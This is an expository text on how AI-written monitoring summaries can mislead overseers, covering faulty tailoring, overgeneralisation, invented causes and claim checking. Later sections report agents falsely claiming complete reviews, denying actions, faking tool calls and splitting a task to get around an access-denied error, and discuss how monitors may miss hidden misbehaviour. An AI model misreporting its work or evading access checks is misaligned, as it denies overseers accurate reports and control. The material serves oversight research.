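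Larsen and colleagues argue that hand-written sentences could not cover every combination of sensor pattern, anomaly and reader. They also cite evidence that giving a model a role does not consistently improve its performance. They use roles to make the instructions easy to review and replace, and do not expect the roles to make the text more accurate.

### Six reports on the same 25 stations

The published excerpts use data from 25 stations on the Danish island of Fyn on 15 February 2026. The detector classified 11 of them as flooded. The reports differ only in the template used.

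*Six excerpts and what the record cannot support*

| Reader | Main content of the excerpt | Claims without a supporting field |
|---|---|---|
| General overview | 11 of 25 stations flooded, mean score 0.789; respond immediately | None among the figures |
| Farmer | Do not drive to nearby fields; expect "deep standing or flowing water" | Depth and flow of the water |
| Agronomist | Low pressure and 88% humidity point to a weather front; expect prolonged soil saturation; assess drainage within 48 hours | State of the soil, now or later |
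| Farm manager | 11 flooded stations and 7 with some water; change routes and avoid one location for 24 hours | How long the water will stay |
| Government agency | 11 detections of flooding; "actions assigned to Regional Emergency Coordinator; municipal notification pending" | Assigned actions and notifications |
| Insurance company | Flood score of 3.003 at one location; "expected total-loss for ground-floor contents"; highest claim priority | Buildings, their contents and any loss |

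The figures agree wherever the excerpts overlap, and most of the advice is sensible. For example, a farmer should probably stay off a flooded field even if nobody has measured the depth of the water. Advice can go beyond the record if readers can recognise it as advice, but statements of fact need a source.

The insurer's excerpt fails this test. No field describes a building, let alone what was on its ground floor. The score of 3.003 means the evidence of flooding was strong, but the model treated it as a sign of severe damage. Larsen and colleagues concede that this excerpt "extrapolates beyond the schema", meaning beyond the fields in the record. The template probably contributed to the error, because it lists "quantified loss estimates" among its topics although the record contains no loss figures.

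The government excerpt has the same problem, although the paper's discussion points it out only in the insurer's. The excerpt says the emergency coordinator already has the task, but the record has no field for who is responsible for a response or whether anyone has contacted the municipality. This invention may be more dangerous than the insurer's, because an official who reads it may see no reason to call, while an insurer would normally inspect the damage before paying. The template covers coordination between agencies and "audit-ready documentation", so the false entry could also be filed as evidence that somebody acted.

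The one-way design protects the flood detector but doesn't keep unsupported text from reaching the reader. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe four safeguards, which belong with the checks needed before anyone sends a summary.

A model told to keep to the data may still add unsupported claims. Williams had three models write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The templates prohibited outside information and told the models to acknowledge missing data. One person then scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Scores were lowest for avoiding unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, compared with 2.29 for the accuracy of facts and figures. No audience consistently received more faithful summaries than the others, but the study had no untailored version for comparison, so it can't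 show whether tailoring itself reduces faithfulness.

An easy precaution is to compare each template with the record before anyone uses it. If a template requires information that the record has no field for, the organisation should either remove that requirement or provide a fixed sentence, such as "The record contains no loss estimates." For example, a template for the benefits regulator might require the number of people harmed by wrong advice. The invented record doesn't contain that number, and a model might well report the 310 confirmable flags as 310 victims.

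There is little evidence that the flood reports work. Four researchers, with expertise in machine learning, security, edge computing and simulation, watched a demonstration and rated the architecture from 1 to 5. Their median rating was 5 for its separation of the detector from the language model and 3.5 for its practical viability. No farmer, insurer, official or other intended reader tested the reports. All four researchers called this the most significant limitation, and one suggested that testing with even three to five people per role would help.

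### Showing each role its own part

Another way to adapt a report is to show each reader only part of it, without rewriting anything. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that staff at the bank BNP Paribas use when they review language models. The dashboard scores a model on technical requirements that other researchers derived from the EU's AI Act. It has separate views for responsible AI, cybersecurity and data science reviewers, and each view shows only the requirements that role is accountable for. The team introduced these views because reviewers answer for different parts of the evidence and use different vocabulary for it. The paper also mentions legal reviewers, but none of the three views is for them.

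Since every view uses the same stored scores, the software can't add a made-up loss estimate to one reader's view. A reviewer can also open a score to see the tests behind it and one of the model's answers. But a filter can hide something important. In an earlier version, a reviewer mistook a score from a simpler substitute check for a result of the full test, because the two looked the same. The dashboard now labels such scores, and the label also appears in exported documents. Every version of a monthly summary should likewise show the limitations beside the figures they apply to.

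Ten people at the bank answered 42 of 60 factual questions correctly with the dashboard, compared with 27 of 60 from the raw result files. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The study did not compare role-based views with a common one, and nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, so it provides almost no evidence about tailoring for non-experts. It does suggest a risk in filtering, since a tidier view can make it harder to notice what is missing. Seven people correctly counted the tests that had run from the raw files, but only three did so on the dashboard, which groups the tests by requirement.

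### Learning a house style from samples

An organisation may find it easier to supply examples than to write detailed style instructions. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes Narrator, a system that explains the predictions of other models. For a house-price prediction, it receives figures for how much each feature, such as living area, raised or lowered the price. The user writes three to five sample explanations, and GPT-4o writes new ones in the same style.

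The researchers produced 2,197 explanations about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malicious PDF files and students' grades. A second GPT-4o prompt graded most qualities of the text, and a word-count formula measured conciseness. All scores below are on a 0-to-4 scale.

*How sample texts affected Narrator's explanations*

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Match with the desired style | Conciseness |
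|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One written by a person | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five written by a person | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One written by a person, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

A single sample provided nearly all the improvement in style, but accuracy and completeness fell. In the last row, the system could use generated samples only if they received perfect grades for accuracy, completeness and style. This looks like a good compromise, but its advantage is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by dataset for the best settings gives an average accuracy of about 3.2, not 3.8.

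Grading errors may also account for some of the lost accuracy. The grader's scores matched people's on 96% of the validation examples, but it wrongly failed a correct explanation about mushrooms. In one set of PDF explanations, every text received 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect this happened because the samples used phrases like "the larger file size", while the grader had no information about how large such files usually are.

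A model that writes monitoring reports could likewise copy "remained low" from an old sample into the report for a month when the rate tripled. The samples should therefore include bad months as well as good ones, and use comparisons only if the fact list contains them. Zytek and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, so we don't know whether a familiar style helps anyone make a decision.

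### The argument over tailoring

The main argument for tailoring is that a report for everyone is too long for some readers and too vague for others. Kellogg and colleagues write that it is hard to meet the needs of health-system leaders, clinicians and technical staff with one standard set of metrics. They recommend workshops in which these groups help design the views they will use. Tailoring also tends to happen whether or not anyone plans it. In the reviews at BNP Paribas, an engineer would run the tests and bring a summary slide to the meeting. Storing the choices about what to include in a template lets anyone with access inspect them, which isn't possible when they are only in an engineer's head.

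The most serious objection to adapting reports is that two overseers may get different pictures of the same system. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a language model to write three kinds of summary. Each kind draws a few complaints about missing information, too few to mean much. The data must be combined before anyone can see that the errors occur when the input is too long. If three department heads each received a report on only their own kind of summary, none of them would find the problem. Kellogg and colleagues therefore want central monitoring with separate views for each group.

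Readers can come away with different pictures even when every sentence they are given is accurate. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) is a benchmark that measures whether a language model gives the same facts to different kinds of people. It does not check whether those facts are true, because a selection of true facts can also shape someone's view. In a monitoring report, the must-report list limits this effect, but the choice of what else to include can still shape a reader's view.

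Assumptions about a reader's interests can also affect what a summary includes. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) compares ways of adapting meeting summaries to a reader's profile and identifies a fault called "profile hallucination", which skews the selection of content. Presumably the model attributes interests to the reader that the profile doesn't contain. The fault was less common when the model first answered questions from the reader's point of view and then used the answers to select content. People can make the same mistake. A team that believes its board "only cares about cost" may leave out a fact that would have changed the board's mind. An operator writing to its regulator also has an incentive to emphasise good news.

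Zhu and colleagues warn that an account shared across all versions can become the authorised interpretation, and that critical scrutiny may require an independent one. A regulator should therefore be able to obtain the fact list and, where privacy law permits, the underlying record. They also note that a single version may be enough for readers with similar needs, so the benefits agency could probably send its board and its minister the same text.

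None of these works tested whether real overseers make better decisions with a tailored report than with a common one. Tailoring is still reasonable, because a board and a regulator have different decisions to make. But the differences should be few, and each reader should be able to see the other versions.

### Two openings for the November report

For the board, the benefits assistant's report could begin:

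> The detector flagged 75 of every 10,000 non-English conversations in November, up from 20 in October. The board needs to decide whether to pay for a review of these flags. The overall rate, the only one with an escalation limit, was 25 in 10,000, below the limit of 30. That rate excludes about 77,000 conversations (13%) that the detector did not scan.

For the regulator, it could begin:

> In November, the detector flagged 75 of every 10,000 non-English conversations (375 of 50,000), up from 20 in October (80 of 40,000). The operator has not tested the detector's current version. The overall rate was 25 in 10,000 (1,250 of 500,000), below the escalation limit of 30. No other rate has an escalation limit. The overall rate leaves out about 77,000 conversations (13% of the total) that the detector could not scan because of a four-day logging failure.

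Both openings contain the two non-English rates, the overall rate, the limit and what it covers, and the number of unscanned conversations. Software can insert these values from the fact list to keep them the same in both versions. The board's opening adds what the board has to decide, and the regulator's adds the counts and the reason for the gap. The missing detector test is on the must-report list, so the board's version has to mention it too, preferably in the next sentence.

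If an operator starts the regulator's version with the overall rate because it is below the limit, a regulator who later sees the board's version could fairly ask why the operator moved the worst figure lower in the report.

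## What a correct-looking summary leaves out or distorts

A summary can mislead an overseer even if every number in it matches the record. Suppose the benefits agency's board received this text about November:

> The assistant remains safe. In November it handled 500,000 conversations, and the detector flagged only 0.25% of them, below the 0.30% escalation limit. The small rise from 0.20% in October was due to heavier use. Three-quarters of the flags that staff reviewed were false alarms, and an audit of 3,000 conversations found no severe case.

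All these figures appear in the invented record or can be calculated from it, so a program checking them against the fact list would probably find nothing wrong. But the board would have no reason to ask about languages other than English, where the flag rate nearly quadrupled. The paragraph contains six kinds of fault.

*Faults in a paragraph with correct numbers*

| Fault | Words in the paragraph | How it arises | What the record supports |
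|---|---|---|---|
| Missing group, gap or denominator | "handled 500,000 conversations" | The writer uses the most convenient total and doesn't split it | The detector scanned 500,000 and missed about 77,000; the non-English flag rate was 0.75% |
| Conclusion broader than the data | "The assistant remains safe" | A finding about one month or sample becomes a general statement | What the detector and the audit found in November |
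| Invented cause | "due to heavier use" | An explanation reads better than a list of facts | The cause is unknown |
| Softened or heightened tone | "only", "small" | No field in the record determines the choice of adjective | The overall rate rose by a quarter |
| Lost uncertainty | "found no severe case" | Ranges and conditions take up space | Up to 0.1% of conversations could be severe |
| Limit met only on average | "below the escalation limit" | The writer compares one overall figure with the limit | The limit does not apply to any single language group |

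Most of these faults are more likely when a summary has to be short, because a general statement takes fewer words than a qualified one and an overall rate takes fewer than a breakdown.

### Missing groups, gaps and denominators

Readers can't question information they don't know is missing. The must-report list prevents omissions that somebody foresaw, such as leaving out the flag rate for each language group, but a writer can still leave out the total that a number came from. For example, "Reviewers confirmed 50 unsafe conversations in November" is true but omits that they read only 200 of the 1,250 flags. If the unread flags were confirmed at the same rate, the month's total would be about 310, so a board member who takes 50 as the total would underestimate it by a factor of about six.

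Percentages can mislead in the same way. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. In those sessions, 22.58% of the episodes of misbehaviour were inaccurate reports by the agents about their own work. A summary that said "Agents misreported their work in 22.58% of 20,574 sessions" would be false even though both numbers are correct, because the percentage is a share of episodes, and most sessions may have had none.

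### Conclusions broader than the data

The best evidence on this fault comes from summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had 10 language models summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers checked whether each of the 4,900 summaries stated its results more broadly than the original, looking for three kinds of change, all of which could easily happen in a monitoring report.

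*How a finding becomes broader*

| Change | Finding | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity disappears | "75 of every 10,000 non-English conversations raised a flag" | "Non-English conversations raised flags" |
| The past becomes the present | "The audit found no severe case" | "The assistant produces no severe cases" |
| A description becomes advice | "The overall rate was below the limit" | "The board does not need to act" |

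Summaries were about twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain such a general conclusion. The difference was especially clear for the 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which contained one.

*Summaries of medical abstracts with a general conclusion (originals: 20%)*

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
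| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for five of these six models, so an organisation can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a reader template will help. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

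Peters and Chin-Yee compared 600 of the models' article summaries with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

The study compared summaries with the original texts and didn't check whether the summaries' claims were true. Some broad statements are justified, and some of the original authors may have been too cautious. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that the researchers tried few types of prompt, concentrated on medical research and compared the models with expert-written summaries rather than with texts for the general public. All the models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to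 current ones. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so an upgrade may not solve the problem.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same two researchers, tested how people and models interpret general statements, rather than repeating the experiment. The researchers showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some versions were general ("statins reduce the risk…"), while others were in the past tense or contained a hedge such as "might". Laypeople rated the general versions as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. The researchers had expected laypeople to give the highest ratings.

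A model may turn a limited finding into a general one, and a lay overseer may then interpret it more broadly than the specialist who supplied the data would. The study doesn't show how directors or ministers would respond, though. Many of them have graduate degrees and would have counted as experts in it, even if they know nothing about AI monitoring.

### Invented causes

The record's figures don't support the explanation that "the small rise was due to heavier use," though it sounds reasonable because use did increase in November. The flag rate is calculated per conversation, so more use alone cannot raise it. Heavier use could still raise it by bringing in a different mix of users, but non-English conversations made up 10% of the total in both months.

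"The rise was due to the new detector" is harder to judge. The detector did change, and a faulty update could easily affect some languages more than others. But nobody has tested this explanation, and board members can't tell from the wording whether the team established the cause or the writer guessed it. If they believe it, they will probably have the detector repaired and not look at the assistant's answers.

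When two facts appear side by side, a model can easily join them with a "because" that the evidence doesn't support. The flood report for the government agency had a similar fault. Adding "cause not established" to the fact list, along with what would settle the question, can make this error less likely. In this case, engineers could run the August version of the detector on November's non-English conversations. If it flags about 0.20% of them, the update is the likely cause. If it also flags about 0.75%, the update is not the cause, and the conversations themselves have changed.

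### Tone and lost uncertainty

Words like "only" and "small" can play down a correct figure, while "surged" can exaggerate it, and models make errors in both directions. *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 study of trust in research summaries, cites work by Tang and colleagues in which some model-written summaries of medical evidence overstated results and others introduced ambiguity that misrepresented the evidence. Readers therefore can't correct for the tone by assuming that a model is always too optimistic.

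Uncertainty tends to disappear in small steps as a statement is shortened. The full statement about November is "If the detector still catches 80% of unsafe conversations, there were about 390 among those it scanned, but the share it catches could be lower or higher." A shorter version is "There were an estimated 390 unsafe conversations", and a still shorter one is "There were 390 unsafe conversations." The last version presents a rough calculation as a count.

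Leaving out the range around an estimate can change a decision. Suppose the board has agreed to hire another reviewer if there are more than 350 confirmable flags in a month. If the summary says only "about 310", the board may conclude that it doesn't need one. But the range is 240 to 390, which includes 350, so the data do not settle the question. A board that saw the range might pay for a larger sample before deciding.

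### Limits that hold only on average

The escalation limit covers only the overall rate. A 0.30% limit for non-English conversations alone would have allowed 150 flags in November, but there were 375. It is correct to write that the overall rate was "below the limit", but a reader will probably take that to mean "acceptable for everyone".

In a similar example, Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested how well AI agents at a simulated bank followed rules for dealing with customers. Four models handled 156 cases each in five software set-ups. Averaged over the models, they handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly, depending on the set-up. A bank that required 85% would have accepted all five. But the agents were right in only 67% to 71% of requests to withdraw from a credit agreement, which customers could do only within 14 days, mainly because they made mistakes with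 dates. The overall averages hide this weakness because the agents did much better on other cases, such as complaints.

Giving every group its own limit would not fully solve the problem. Suppose 500 conversations a month are in one language and their true flag rate is 0.20%. The detector would flag one of them on average, but two flags would put the rate at 0.40%. Chance alone would set off a false alarm in about one month out of four. For small groups, it is better to combine several months before comparing the rate with a limit, and to state in the summary that the monthly figure is too uncertain to use alone.

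### Results that a model does not expect

A monitoring summary is most useful when the result is surprising. But surprising data might be harder for a language model to report, because they may conflict with what it learned in training. The model could replace a surprising figure with a more plausible one.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with facts about the Czech Republic and Slovakia. They made a false version of many facts by swapping names, places or dates, and a fictional version with invented names. Nine models then wrote the facts as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. Another model, Kimi K3, rated from 1 to 5 how faithful each text was to the facts supplied, whether or not those facts were true. The researchers chose it partly because its ratings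 of a sample agreed well with their own.

The effect was very small. True facts received an average score of 4.49, fictional ones 4.46 and false ones 4.44. For the two largest models, the scores for true and false facts were 4.94 and 4.92. Even these differences may be due to the judge, which gave higher scores than the human raters did, especially for true facts. The gap between true and false facts was more than three times as large when the judge was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with people. A team using only this judge might have concluded that models often resist data they don't believe.

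Individual errors can still be serious. Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve all values exactly, but when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote the true date, 1620. An average can hide such errors. A gap of 0.05 points could arise if about one text in 80 fell from the best score to the worst and the rest stayed the same. Telling the models to treat all the supplied facts as authoritative barely changed the scores.

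These results are mildly reassuring for monitoring reports, but they don't transfer directly. A model can't have memorised November's flag rate for an invented benefits assistant the way it may have memorised the date of a famous battle. Any conflict with the monitoring data would come from general expectations, such as that an update makes a system better, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also used open models that ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. An organisation could test this itself by changing a few values in an old record to make the result surprising and checking whether the summary still reports them.

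### OpenAI's report on its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's internal reasoning, and assigns a category and severity level. People review the suspicious cases.

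The monitoring system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real conversations triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an AI deceptively pursues a hidden goal. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these came from internal red-teaming, in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour.

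Shortening this to "OpenAI found no serious misbehaviour in tens of millions of sessions and about 1,000 moderate cases" would keep the numbers right but distort their meaning. An alert is the monitor's judgement, not a confirmed case. The count of zero covers only real conversations, while the 1,000 includes tests. Because "many" could mean 300 or 900, nobody outside OpenAI can work out from these figures how often agents misbehaved without provocation.

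How reassuring the zero is depends on how many serious cases the monitor would catch. If it catches a share *s* of them and there were *k* cases, the probability that it raises no alert at all is

$$(1-s)^k$$

If the monitor catches 80% of cases, the chance that it would miss two out of two is only 4%, so zero alerts would be good evidence that there was at most one case. If it catches 10%, it would still have about a 5% chance of missing all of 28 cases, and if it catches 1%, it would have the same chance of missing all of almost 300. These figures assume that the monitor is equally likely to catch each case and that each catch is independent of the others, which is optimistic if the agents have learned a common way of hiding. OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

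OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but employees mostly report what they notice, and they would overlook a well-hidden problem. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system, mainly in custom or local set-ups. This share is small, but 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000, and these set-ups may carry unusual risks.

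The disclosure does show that monitoring led to improvements. One agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting up a task so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. This supports a causal claim better than most monitoring summaries can, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and observed what happened.

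OpenAI wrote in the disclosure that it had so far seen no evidence of motivations beyond the original task, such as self-preservation or scheming. A critic publicly objected that this sounds as if the models simply want to complete their tasks, which other evidence in the disclosure seemed to contradict. In the critic's view, OpenAI could at most claim that the models don't seem to care about what happens long after a session ends.

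A researcher who worked on the monitoring replied that this was the main point and that the wording could have been better. The critic had also asked whether OpenAI's latest model can be trusted to monitor itself. The researcher shared this concern but defended using the most powerful models as monitors, partly because the main misbehaviour OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. One reported case doesn't fit that description easily. After hundreds of automated requests for the time, an agent began writing instructions to delete files, apparently to manipulate whoever was asking. OpenAI regarded this as confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop.

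The critic seems to be right about the wording. "No evidence of other motivations" is a statement about what the monitor found, and readers can easily take it as a statement about what the models want. A fairer summary for a board would be:

> In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions. No real conversations triggered its highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses.

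### Summaries based on an agent's own account

An organisation may ask an agent to read its monitoring files and report what it found. The report will describe the agent's own work as well as the data, with statements such as "I reviewed all 26 daily logs." Checking the report's numbers against the files won't reveal whether that statement is false, because the files don't show what the agent read.

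Smyth and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 12 models five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as a security audit or a review of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within the amount of text each model could handle, and nothing prevented the agents from reading them. They then compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

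Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in only about one in five did it admit it. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The mix of false claims and omissions varied widely across models. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in eight of its 82 incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in 54. A reviewer who checked only for false statements would consider it one of the most honest models in the study, but its users would be almost as badly informed as users of the other models.

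The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew to look further. Having an agent delegate work to other agents increased the number of files read but did not make agents more honest about incomplete reviews.

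Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the final text may prefer a confident report. They did not test this. OpenAI tried to reduce the problem in an earlier model by rewarding honest admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

The rates probably overstate the problem for simpler work. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, partly because agents did not reliably show the behaviour on easier ones. Working from a monthly fact list of a dozen entries is much easier, so the results matter more for an agent that must read hundreds of incident notes before writing "no recurring problems found". A language model classified the final reports, although the file counts came directly from the logs.

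Agents can also deny something they did. In the banking simulation, Huyut found 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule. Two language models acting as judges agreed that in 26.1% of them, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just carried out. The judge that counted more denials put the figure at 41.3%. Typically, an agent processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer it couldn't because the deadline had passed, so anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

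The size of this effect is uncertain because the customer's second message was scripted and often assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denial. Huyut therefore treats the result as exploratory. A rule-based check found the reverse error, in which an agent claimed to have completed an action it had not taken, in only 0.1% of all episodes. In the file reviews, however, false claims of completion were common. How agents misreport their work evidently depends on the task, so an organisation can't protect itself by watching for only one kind of error.

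The danger would increase if the agency allowed the benefits assistant to submit applications as well as answer questions. The detector scans conversations, so it would miss an application that the assistant submitted and then denied submitting. The count of submitted applications should come from the system that receives them. Even an agent's log can be unreliable if the agent can influence it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, the entries that record which programs an agent used.

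### Summaries of summaries

Directors may read an AI summary of the text an organisation sends them instead of the text itself. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that directors use AI to summarise long papers and answer their questions. An executive at IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told him that boards still mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. Several of the people he quotes sell software or services to boards, so the article is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

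Each further summary can remove something that the previous writer took care to include. The November report might shrink like this:

1. The monitoring team writes that the overall flag rate was 25 in 10,000, below the limit of 30, that the non-English rate rose from 20 to 75, that the limit does not apply to single languages and that the detector missed about 77,000 conversations.
2. A manager's cover note reads "The flag rate was below the limit, although flags increased in some languages."
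3. A director's AI tool produces "AI assistant: flag rate below limit."

Each version is a fairly reasonable summary of the one before it, but the last one omits everything the board needed. The must-report list does not prevent this, because it applies only to the monitoring team's text. If each step had, for illustration, an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving three steps. In practice the losses are unlikely to be independent, because writers will often agree on which caveats can be cut.

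People make these errors as well. Tarre first reports that no real conversations triggered OpenAI's highest severity level, but by the end of the article writes that there were "no highest-severity incidents". The later wording implies that nothing that serious happened, when Tarre had only reported that no conversation set off an alert at that level.

Another example is the press coverage of research on overgeneralisation. In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe model summaries as nearly five times more likely than human ones to contain broad generalisations, based on an odds ratio of 4.85. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so if 20% of human summaries were too broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of model summaries were, which is less than three times as many. Live Science then reported in *AI chatbots oversimplify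 scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". Both numbers are correct, but they come from different parts of the study. The comparison with experts used only 600 summaries, none of them from Llama.

A board pack often contains a written summary and the table behind it, and the two may disagree. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested which one a model follows. They generated series of 16 risk values between 0 and 1 and wrote short descriptions without numbers (for example, that the risk was low but rising). A model received a series and a description that pointed in opposite directions and had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. Only one of the two was right.

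All the models did very well when they had only the correct source. When sources disagreed, the Qwen3 models usually followed the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text. Most models gave more weight to whatever was presented last. The models generally followed the more recent source, but they were worse at discounting a source marked as incomplete or corrupted. An external forecast had the strongest influence. In some conditions, Qwen3 and Gemma almost always followed a wrong forecast over data that contradicted it.

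The seven models were small, the data was artificial, and the models had to choose between two answers. They couldn't report that their sources disagreed, which would have been the most helpful response. A director's AI tool could do so, but only if it detects the conflict. If the cover note describes the assistant as stable but the table shows the non-English rate rising from 20 to 75 in 10,000, the director may get either version, depending on which model the tool uses and whether the note or the table comes last. A note that the flag rate excludes about 77,000 conversations is the kind of warning these models tended to give too little weight.

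## Checking a summary against the data before it is sent

Reading a draft from start to finish is a poor way to find these faults, because a fluent paragraph tends to seem right as a whole. It is more reliable to take the text apart and compare each piece with the record. This takes five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which can be true or false on its own.
2. Link each claim to the fields in the record that it depends on.
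3. Recompute the value from those fields.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not checkable.
5. Compare the text with the must-report list and write down every missing item.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because a sentence like "Flags rose by 56% because more people used the service" contains a figure, a claim about use and a claim about cause. Anyone who judges the sentence as a whole may accept it because the figure is right. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) describes a group of language models that check claims against tables. Under its guidelines, the models should accept a claim if the main part is supported, even if a side clause cannot be verified, and in a monitoring report that clause is often an invented cause.

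The recomputation should start from the raw record, because a checker that uses the fact list will pass any mistake in the list. The checker also needs a rounding rule. In *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a test of how well models write reports from tables, three models separately write database queries for each figure, and the figure passes if at least two agree within 1%. A 1% tolerance is too loose near a limit, because a true flag rate of 0.301% could appear as 0.299%, below the 0.30% escalation limit. For monitoring, it is safer to require the exact rounded value in the fact list.

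A claim is supported if the recomputed value matches and the words describe what the field measures. It is contradicted if the record shows something different, and not checkable if the record lacks the data to check it. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, are more lenient about uncheckable claims. They count a statement as an error only if it is false in the real world, so a lucky guess is acceptable, and they argue that this is closer to what users want. This works for basketball reports, where anyone can look up the result. But if a summary blames the new detector for November's rise without data to support it, the board is acting on a guess, even if the explanation later turns out to be true.

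Two simple scores summarise the result:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the text}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{must-report facts in the text}}{\text{all must-report facts}}$$

Claims that cannot be checked lower the faithfulness score. The score helps a team compare methods or track quality over several months, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to send a particular report. A report with 19 correct claims and one false claim about the escalation limit would score 95%, but nobody should send it.

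### A flawed draft and its correction

Suppose the team receives this draft about November:

> Unsafe advice rose 56% because more people used the service. No severe incidents occurred. All indicators stayed within limits.

The three sentences contain five claims.

*Checking the draft against the invented record*

| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice rose 56% | Flags rose from 800 to 1,250, or 56%; no field counts unsafe advice | Not checkable |
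| More people used the service | Scanned conversations rose from 400,000 to 500,000, or 25% | Supported |
| Heavier use caused the rise | At October's flag rate, 500,000 conversations would have produced 1,000 flags, not 1,250 | Contradicted |
| No severe incidents occurred | Staff found none in 3,000 conversations; nobody audited the rest | Not checkable |
| All indicators stayed within limits | Only the overall flag rate has a limit (0.25%, limit 0.30%) | Not checkable |

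The 56% figure is correct, but it measures the wrong quantity. Most of the flags that staff reviewed were false alarms, and a flag may concern what the user wrote rather than the advice. The estimated number of confirmable flags nearly doubled, but the range of that estimate is wide enough that the true increase could be 56%.

Only the second of the five claims is supported, so faithfulness is 20%. Even that is generous, because the record counts conversations, not people. A stricter checker would mark the second claim as not checkable and score the summary 0%. An organisation that wants to compare scores over time should therefore write down how it decides such cases.

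A simple program that compares each limit in the record with its indicator might return "true" for the last claim, because the record has only one limit and the assistant met it. But someone who reads "all indicators" will assume that the other indicators have limits too.

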